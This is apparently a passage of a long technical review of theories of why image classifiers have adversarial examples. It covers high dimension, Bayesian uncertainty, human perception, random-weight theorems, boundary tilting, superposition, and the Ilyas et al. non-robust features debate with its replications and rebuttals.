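Shafahi and colleagues argue that adding dimensions need not make a classifier easier to fool. If each pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a block of b × b identical pixels, the image has b² times as many values. Euclidean distances and the image's own length both grow by a factor of b, so the best possible classifier is exactly as hard to fool as before. In their experiments, however, networks trained in the ordinary way were easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Even so, 56 × 56 digits, with 3,136 values, were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072. They attribute this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength.

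But copying pixels adds no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (June 2026) instead shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images in ten classes, one for each image generator. For every collection and size, they trained four network designs, once each with no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or a denoiser, making 192 networks in all. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network on each image.

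The table shows how large a perturbation is enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The group reports mean squared errors, converted here into the typical change per value (in steps out of 255) and into Euclidean length.

| Collection | Typical change, 64 pixels | Typical change, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
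| Seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The authors conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension rises. By their measure, the perturbation needed shrinks by a factor of between 6 and 23. By Euclidean length, though, the larger pictures needed longer perturbations in all three collections, because the change to each value was smaller but was spread over 39 times as many values.

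If the added pixels only duplicated existing ones, as in the enlarged digits, the typical change would stay the same. If the images filled the cube evenly, the Euclidean length would stay about the same and the typical change would fall by a factor of 6.25. Both results fall between these predictions, with measured factors of 3.9, 2.4 and 4.8.

How much of this is due to dimension itself is unclear. Three of the four designs were pretrained on ImageNet photographs and may suit some image sizes better than others. The most robust network for the largest AI-generated images first shrinks every picture to 224 × 224, so its result is little evidence about 400-pixel inputs. Localisation was stronger at higher resolutions, which takes the data even further from the assumptions of the inevitability theorems, but the networks still became more fragile. The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry,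 the data or the networks. Forcing a particular wrong label took somewhat larger changes than causing any wrong label, with mean squared errors 2.2 to 3.9 times as high on average.

### Classifiers that can be unsure

All of these theorems assume that the classifier gives every input a label. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, consider a classifier that can indicate uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many sets of weights, counting a set more heavily the better it explains the training data. The sets give the same prediction where the data determine the answer, but their predictions can differ far from the data, and the average then has low confidence.

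Gal and Smith prove that such a model has no adversarial examples under two conditions. It must treat all inputs that differ only in ways that don't affect the label as equivalent, and its uncertainty must rise quickly enough away from the training data and their equivalents. Near those points, its output changes too little to alter a confident, correct answer. Elsewhere it is not confident, and Gal and Smith count only confident errors as adversarial. In the task with two spheres, a model that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere.

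They acknowledge that they have not proved that a model meeting both conditions exists. Their argument also depends heavily on the definition. Shafahi and colleagues point out that if a classifier can answer "don't know", an attacker can still do damage by pushing ordinary images into that category.

Tests of real Bayesian networks have given conflicting results. Gal and Smith tested one on artificial digits, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling the weights. An attack that changed each value by up to 0.2 altered 32% of the network's answers, and random noise of the same size altered 23%, compared with 97% and 3% for an ordinary network. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reports that Bayesian networks trained by this method became more robust to one-step attacks as they became more accurate. But in *Attacking Bayes*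 (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues fooled Bayesian networks with fairly simple attacks, including networks that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work claiming inherent robustness. The idealised theorem still holds, but there is little reason to think that existing Bayesian networks meet its conditions.

### Is human vision a counterexample?

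Pal and colleagues cite people as classifiers that are accurate and robust, though not perfectly. Fawzi and colleagues argue that if small perturbations cannot fool people, then no smooth generator with very many independent inputs can describe natural images.

It is hard to test whether small perturbations fool people. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so experimenters have to use perturbations made for networks. Since human judgment sets the right label, an unhurried observer can hardly be wrong. Experimenters therefore look for mistakes people make when hurried, or for slight preferences.

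In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People classified the pictures less accurately with perturbations designed to fool several networks at once than with the same perturbations turned upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for instance. People chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo obtained much stronger effects by computing perturbations on adversarially trained networks. Those perturbations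 often changed the category people reported, but they were far larger than those needed to fool an ordinary network.

So people respond to some of the same patterns as networks, and their true boundary distance may be shorter than anyone has measured. But people showed a preference only slightly above chance, while ordinary networks confidently misclassify clear photographs after changes that people cannot see. Human vision is therefore good evidence that accurate classifiers need not be as fragile as ordinary networks, but much weaker evidence that a classifier can be free of adversarial examples.

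### Networks or dimensions?

Some arguments for vulnerability do depend on the classifier being a neural network. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) objects that concentration of measure explains nothing if natural images lie deep inside the regions with their labels. Its own argument uses the fact that many networks are linear within small regions of the input space. In such a region, each of the network's m label scores is a linear function of the input, so adjusting about m input values is usually enough to move the scores in any desired direction. An attacker can reach any label by adjusting the same few inputs in one region after another. On MNIST, which has ten labels, changing the same 11 pixels was enough to make the network classify a digit as any other, although the method allows pixel values outside the valid range.

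The theorems show that nearby errors are unavoidable for imperfect classifiers when the data are spread widely through a high-dimensional space. This is not specific to neural networks, because on an evenly covered sphere any classifier with a modest error rate has adversarial examples. High dimension alone does not make them unavoidable, since Pal and colleagues' example has a robust solution in any number of dimensions. Photographs are not spread that widely, and for them the distance to the boundary also depends on how the network learned. Adversarial training made that distance ten times as long on the same CIFAR-10 images, with the same 3,072 dimensions.

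## Does training put the boundary so close to the data?

A network's decision boundary already passes close to most inputs before training begins. An untrained network has random weights, so its labels are arbitrary and changing one doesn't count as an error. But the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label is still well defined, and it gives a baseline for judging what training does.

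### Random weights

The simplest case is a random linear function, f(x) = w · x, whose sign gives the label. An input x with d values of typical size 1 has a length of about √d. If the d weights in w are drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 1/d, the length of w is about 1. The score w · x then has a variance of ‖x‖²/d, which is about 1, so its typical size is also about 1. The distance from x to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of w, so it is typically about 1 too.

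For d = 3,072, the input x has length 55 and the boundary is about 1 away. The boundary is this close because random directions in so many dimensions, like those of x and the weight vector w, are almost perpendicular, so x runs nearly parallel to the boundary. Larger weights would not change the distance, because they increase the score and the length of w by the same factor.

Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that, for nearly all choices of random weights in a ReLU network, some perturbation of a given input x changes the sign of the output. The size of this perturbation is about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. The theorem requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

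For an input of length √d, the output is at most about √(ln d). The proof shows that the gradient's length stays above a fixed constant throughout a ball with radius proportional to √(ln d). Following the gradient across this ball therefore changes the output enough to reverse its sign. Unlike the theorems based on concentration of measure, this one holds for any distribution of inputs, because it relies on the weights instead of the data.

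*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) reports that an earlier paper by Bubeck and others extended the result to general two-layer networks. It then proves the result for any fixed depth, without requiring each layer to be narrower than the last. Near a given input, such a network is almost exactly linear, so a single step along the gradient is enough to flip the sign of the output. Very deep random networks are an exception because their output is nearly constant, so there is no nearby boundary to cross.

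The theorem applies to extremely wide networks. The proof as written requires the narrowest layer to be wider than the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, or a higher power for deeper networks. If the widest layer has 1,000 units, the logarithm is 6.9, so the narrowest would need more than 6.9²⁴⁰ units, a number with more than 200 digits. The effect does not seem to need such widths, because experiments in the earlier paper also showed signs of it in deeper networks.

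If a typical value in a CIFAR-10 photograph is 0.5, the photograph has a length of about 28 as a vector, and a random linear boundary would be about 0.5 away. In the ordinary trained network that Paiton and colleagues tested, a change of length 0.25 or less was enough to cause an error for 98 of 100 photographs. Daniely and Schacham trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones, with each picture rescaled to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, they could change the label by moving the picture a few units, compared with about 1 unit for networks with random weights.

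Ordinary training therefore moves the boundary enough to put nearly all the photographs on the correct side, but leaves it about as close to them as it would be by chance. Adversarial training can keep the boundary farther away, so we still need to explain why ordinary training doesn't.

### Many small changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the problem to the nearly linear way that networks respond to their inputs. Its fast gradient sign method moves each of the n input values by ε in the direction that helps the attack. A linear score w · x whose weights have an average size of m then changes by

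ε × m × n.

The limit ε does not depend on n, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n. In high dimensions, many imperceptible changes to the input can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

The paper's main evidence is that this attack, which is exact for a linear score, also works on nonlinear networks. When the attack moved every pixel value by a quarter of its range, a linear classifier for MNIST got 99.9% of the digits wrong and a deep network got 89.4% wrong. The paper also links the problem to the choice of nearly linear units, which researchers use because they are easy to train. Networks of radial basis function units, which respond only near one point, got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong and had low confidence in those answers. But every attempt to train a deep network nonlinear enough to resist the attack ended with a high error rate on the training data.

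Tanay and Griffin object that this arithmetic leaves out the size of the original score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, w · x also grows in proportion to n, so the attack's effect relative to the score stays constant. To test this, they trained one linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in images of 28 × 28 pixels, and another on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required changing the small images by a Euclidean distance of 4.6 and the large ones by 31. That is a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

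Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about the weights. Suppose that an image has 3,072 values, each either +0.5 or −0.5, and that an attacker may change each by 8/255. If the weights are random, the terms of w · x mostly cancel, so the score grows only as √n, and the attack can change it by nearly three times its typical size. If every weight has the same sign as its pixel value, no terms cancel, and the same attack changes the score by only 6%. The linear explanation therefore works well for weights that are largely unrelated to the image, as in an untrained network, and poorly for weights that training has aligned with what distinguishes the classes.

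Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task where this alignment is perfect. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its weights were close to zero on the left and equal on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and then a person could not tell which class the image belongs to either. This classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

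### Tilted boundaries

Training often produces a worse alignment than this, and accuracy on test data may not reveal it. Suppose that the centres of two classes are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and that the data vary widely along the first axis but hardly at all along the second. A vertical boundary through the origin separates the classes, and so does a boundary tilted towards the horizontal:

| Tilt from vertical | Distance from each class centre | How far off the first axis a point with x₁ = 1 must be to get the wrong label |
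|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | No distance is enough |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.017 |

If no data point is more than 0.01 off the axis, all four boundaries correctly label every point with x₁ = 1, but the last is 57 times closer to the class centres than the first. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They prove that if the data don't vary in some direction, a boundary can tilt almost completely in that direction without changing any labels. If the data vary slightly in that direction, few labels change. In one of their examples, the standard deviation along the second axis is a thousandth of that along the first, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels.

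They argue that training tilts the boundary when it overfits, that is, when it fits accidents of the training examples. Regularisation means restraining this, for example by penalising large weights. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white task with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below a 2.5% error rate on new data. With suitable regularisation, the boundary tilted by 3° from the one halfway between the class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted all the training images, including the noise, and its boundary tilted by 87°. Faint changes that looked like noise could then fool it. For the 3s and 7s, the tilt rose from 4° under the strongest regularisation to 83° under the weakest, and the test error was lowest in between.

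Tanay and Griffin suggest that a nonlinear form of tilting, also caused by overfitting, explains the adversarial examples of deep networks. Their evidence is mainly that the perturbations look alike. One of their own results makes overfitting a doubtful cause. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the classifier's test error was only 1.2%, but its boundary tilted by about 86°. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also reports that several general remedies for overfitting, such as averaging multiple networks, did little to make networks less vulnerable.

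A boundary can also be tilted because of the network's random starting weights. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights of a first-layer unit by adding multiples of the training images. If a corner pixel is black in every digit, its value is always 0, so these steps never change the weights attached to it. They keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. An attacker can exploit these weights by brightening the pixel. Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so the argument holds only approximately for them.

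### A boundary that clings to the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) argues that training pulls the boundary towards the data. It starts from the common view that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a thin sheet with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

Imagine a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue training examples scattered across it. Suppose the boundary starts as a surface well above the sheet, and the network labels everything below it blue. This mislabels the red examples, so training pushes the surface down wherever there is a red cluster. In the first phase, called clinging, the whole surface quickly comes down to the sheet. In the second, slower phase, it develops shallow dimples that take it just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. The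 boundary therefore stays close to the sheet instead of forming the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters. Every example is then on the correct side, but a short vertical step carries it across.

Both phases appeared in a small network trained on points along a line in two dimensions and on a flat sheet in three. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary of a standard deep network was already small at the start, fell rapidly during the first few passes through the training data, and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the clinging phase, but it does not show which way the boundary faces.

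To find that out, they approximated the sheet near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and reconstructs it. They then ran one attack that could move only along the approximate sheet and another that could move only at right angles to it. The right-angle attack succeeded at a distance within 3% of an unrestricted attack's. The attack along the sheet had to go several times as far, and they take this as support for their model.

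By the square-root law for random subspaces, a boundary with no particular relation to the sheet would give much the same result, a factor of about √(n/k):

| Dataset | Input values, n | Dimensions of the sheet, k | Distance along the sheet, relative to an unrestricted attack | Prediction for k random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
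| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where attacking along the sheet was harder than attacking along a random set of directions. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the angle between ordinary adversarial perturbations and the sheet. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular to the sheet than random vectors would be. The researchers still argue that the networks rely mainly on directions off the sheet, but nearly all directions in such a large space are off the sheet.

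The approximation of the sheet was also rough. The average CIFAR-10 photograph was 7.88 away from its reconstruction, about 26 times its distance from the nearest error the unrestricted attack found. The measured curvature does not obviously fit the model either. A dimple should curve around the image it accommodates, but Paiton and colleagues found that, on average, the boundaries of ordinary networks curve away from the image. However, most of the directions they measured may lie off the sheet, where the model implies little about curvature.

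### Robust networks that training does not find

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, for some data, training leads to a fragile network even though a robust one exists. It studies two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual loss functions for two classes, gradient flow tends towards networks with a large margin, meaning that the lowest score for a correct label on the training data is high relative to the size of the network's weights. In some settings, every network that meets the standard conditions for a maximum margin is vulnerable to small perturbations, and a single perturbation works for all the training examples.

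A simplified case shows how a large margin can go with a nearby boundary. Take 200 training points in 3,072 dimensions, 100 from each class, all at right angles to one another and 55 long. Points from different classes are 78 apart, so there is plenty of room between them. A two-layer network can separate them in either of two ways:

- It can have one unit for each training point, which switches on only when the input is more than halfway towards that point. An attacker then has to move a training point by at least 28 to reach the boundary.
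- It can have one unit for each class, which responds to the sum of that class's points. This takes much smaller weights, so the margin is larger, but the boundary is only √(3,072/200) = 3.9 away.

In the second network, an attacker can take a small step along each of the 200 directions at once, and the effects add up. The same perturbation works on every point of a class, and its reverse works on the other class. Maximising the margin favours the second network because the margin depends on the size of the weights and doesn't measure how far the data is from the boundary in the input space.

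This is the clearest evidence that the learning procedure can cause the vulnerability, because a robust alternative existed for the same data. But the theorem covers only two-layer networks in particular settings, and photographs are far from perpendicular to one another.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, make a broader claim, that any training procedure with a fixed architecture gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. They construct classification tasks and data distributions for which three things are true with high probability:

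1. Some network of the chosen size labels all the training and test data correctly.
2. Every network of that size makes errors arbitrarily close to some of those data points, after a change to at most two input values.
3. A network of a different size labels all the data correctly and has no errors within some small distance of any data point.

The second statement applies to every network of the chosen size, however its weights were set. The theorem is therefore about what such networks can represent, and does not show that gradient descent fails to find a robust network when one of that size exists.

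The result of Bastounis and colleagues also requires an enormous amount of data. The number of training and test points must be proportional to the product of the widths of all the hidden layers (each plus one), raised to the power 1.5. For ten layers of 1,000 units, that is about 10⁴⁵. The distance in the third statement shrinks with the fourth power of the amount of data, so even the stable network may withstand only minute perturbations. The result establishes a real limit on fixed architectures, but it does little to explain why a network trained on 50,000 photographs is vulnerable.

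### More features than dimensions

Since 2025, several papers have attributed adversarial examples to how networks store information. Researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as having wheels. They often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up part of the others. This arrangement, called superposition, causes little trouble when few features are present at once.

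A network with four classes and a layer of only two units shows how an attacker can exploit superposition. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are the evidence for each class, and the right label is the class with the most evidence. The two units compute x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. These are the scores for classes 1 and 2, and their negatives are the scores for classes 3 and 4. For the input (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0), the first two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the network correctly chooses class 1. An attacker changes the input to (0.76, 0.64, 0.14, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the scores are now 0.62 and 0.64, so the network chooses class 2. The attack worked partly because the added evidence for class 3 lowered the score for class 1, though it is irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, superposition has tilted the boundary between these two classes by 45°.

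Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on larger versions of this task. The task has an exact rule, so they could recompute the right label after every attack instead of assuming it had not changed. The perturbations projected gradient descent found closely matched the direction their theory predicts, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores.

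Their other tests are more convincing. When they gave the layer as many dimensions as classes, the features became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept the layer's width fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. The arrangement of the features also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into the same arrangement.

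In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when each feature was rarer in the data. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one kind of attack. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

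Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated this with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which Elimadi identifies with the useful but fragile features that other researchers have found in image data. The experiment's design made this result almost inevitable. Weak features never exceeded 0.2, while strong ones went up to 6. The permitted perturbation was a tenth of the average input's length, which is roughly five times the size of a weak feature, or more, so no network could have recovered the weak features reliably under attack.

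The evidence from realistic networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of an ImageNet network with different degrees of robustness. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a small number of learned features. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its outputs, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. But robust networks may respond to less detail, which would also make their outputs easier to rebuild. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes a 2025 study by Bereska and others in which the number of features, counted in a different way, sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

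Stevinson's group tested superposition more directly in image classifiers by inserting a narrow layer just before the output. In CIFAR-10 networks with only two units in this layer, the overlaps between classes largely predicted which other class scores an attack would raise or lower, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16. But Shi and colleagues note that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly constant across these widths. The wider networks should have been much harder to fool if overlaps in this layer were the main cause of the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter, but nobody has found a way to remove it from a realistic network and see whether the nearby errors disappear.

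## Do adversarial examples come from the data?

Overfitting, leftover random weights and overlapping features are flaws in a network, and a better network trained on the same photographs might avoid them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace much of the vulnerability to the photographs instead. They argue that photographs contain patterns too faint for people to see, and that these patterns help predict the right label, even for new photographs. Because ordinary training rewards only correct labels, a network uses the faint patterns as readily as the visible ones. An attacker can then mislead the network by reversing a faint pattern, which takes only a faint change to the photograph.

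### Useful but fragile patterns

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a single number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. (This is a wider sense of the word than in work on superposition.) With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted change to each image:

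average of ( min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make the average agreement negative.

Suppose an image has two values, which vary independently within each class. The first, x₁, averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, x₂, averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. After rescaling, x₁ has an average agreement of 0.71 with the label, which the attacker can lower only to 0.57. The agreement for x₂ is 0.89, which the attacker can lower to −0.89.

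| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| x₂ only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, weighted for the highest accuracy | 98.7% | 9.0% |

The most accurate classifier uses the score x₁ + 40x₂. Its boundary is 0.125 from the centre of each class, whereas a boundary that ignored x₂ would be 1 away. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, the boundary is tilted by about 89°. Overfitting does not cause this tilt, and more training data would not remove it, because the tilt improves accuracy on new images.

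Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this example, with two bell-shaped clouds of data in any number of dimensions. They attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's measure treats all directions alike, but under the measure implied by the data, a small step counts as a large one in directions where the data vary little.

### Filtering the training images

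To find out whether real photographs have such features, the group built a CIFAR-10 training set that was meant to contain only robust ones.

1. They adversarially trained a network against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5.
2. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x.
3. They gave the altered image the label of x.
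4. They trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test images.

Any pattern that the adversarially trained network ignores should be left over from the random starting image, so it should be unrelated to the new label. For comparison, the group also filtered the images through an ordinary network.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
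|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so the data do affect its vulnerability to adversarial examples. But making the filter that changed those images required adversarial training, so the robustness did not come from the photographs alone.

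Later tests found less of this robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured a robust accuracy of 12.37% with AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, when each value could change by 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, report 42.2% at a limit of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network reached 83.2% and 61.6% at the same limits. They then used the network trained on filtered images as a new filter. The images it produced looked much like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that it had gone back to using fragile patterns. Crawford and colleagues think that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so no filter of this kind can separate them completely.

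### Learning from wrong labels

The other main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues kept the fragile patterns and made the visible content useless or misleading.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training image, by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so that the network gave it a chosen target label.
3. They replaced the image's correct label with the target label.
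4. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled images alone.
5. They tested it on unaltered test photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, the researchers picked the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labeled every bird "cat" and every deer "dog". They repeated both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

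| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. Crawford's group repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels.

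The next-class result surprised people because every training image looked mislabelled. A person who learned from birds labelled "cat" would call the birds in the test set cats and score close to zero. The new network gave test photographs their correct label 43.7% of the time and the next-class label only 16.2% of the time. The test photographs were unaltered, so whatever the network used to recognise real cats must also have been present in the perturbations that made birds pass for cats.

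Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) compare two possible worlds. In World 1, perturbations exploit quirks of one network that have no bearing on real photographs. A second network trained on the altered images would learn those quirks and do badly on the test. In World 2, the perturbations reverse patterns that real photographs contain, and the second network can use those patterns.

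A control with the adversarially trained network supports this reasoning. When that network supplied the perturbations, a new network trained on the next-class version had 5.8% accuracy on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. The perturbations contained too little of the fragile patterns, so the new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

The random-label version is weaker evidence, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a comment on the paper. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels reduce its average agreement with the label to 0. If the attack then shifts each image's value by 0.1 towards its new label, the agreement rises to 0.1, which could be enough for a network to learn a visible, robust feature. With next-class labels, the robust features start out strongly associated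 with the wrong class, and a shift of 0.1 cannot reverse that.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was merely copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it cannot be copying weights, because the result also holds when the two networks have different designs. They add that copying useful patterns is what they claim happens. Other explanations also fit the result. The second network may be learning the first network's decision boundary, since every relabelled image lies on the side of that boundary that matches its new label. The dimpled-manifold model explains the result in roughly this way. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that overlap inside the network. Their account requires the features to be useful, so it conflicts with World 1 more than with World 2.

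### Errors that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper. Buckner notes that even researchers who were initially sceptical replicated and extended the results. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted the experiment but showed that a different attack reverses its outcome.

Suppose that an attacker wants a network to label a dog "aeroplane". Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient will probably make the picture slightly bluer, and this gives a second network something useful to learn. To prevent that, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. The attack on the original network f then minimises

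L(f, x, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label),

where the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term moves f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the others on the right one. A change that affects a pattern all the networks use would raise the second term, so the attack has to find a weakness peculiar to f.

Nakkiran compared this attack with standard projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255 per value:

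| Test | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the attacked network the target label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gives a newly trained network the same label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Next-class experiment, accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Next-class experiment, accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fool the attacked network almost every time but hardly ever fool another network. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful. If the images of birds are labeled as cats, it learns to classify birds as cats. Crawford and colleagues confirmed that networks trained on such images don't learn the correct labels. Their accuracy was 7.8% when each training image was labeled as the next class and 11.3% when the labels were random.

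Nakkiran also constructed a task whose data have no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to change the network's classification of almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting can therefore produce nearby errors by itself, as Tanay and Griffin had found with a linear classifier.

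Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition. Adding a large multiple of a pixel that is always black in the data to any robust feature creates a new feature. It agrees with the old one on every real image, but an attacker can change it by brightening that pixel. The definition counts this new feature as useful and non-robust, so almost any dataset has such features, whatever its geometry. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows these hybrids, but point out that hybrids could not explain the next-class result, because an attack on one would change only the useless part, and the second network would fail on real photographs.

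In their response, Engstrom and colleagues agree that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They argue that fixing networks' quirks will not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on fragile patterns. Nakkiran's results are consistent with this claim, which is weaker than the one in the original paper's title.

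### Other images and other ways of training

The relabelling experiment tests only whether non-robust features help predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether they also help networks that learn without labels. They used three such learning methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. They trained new networks on images filtered through either an ordinary or a robust network, then fitted a linear classifier to the features each new network had learned.

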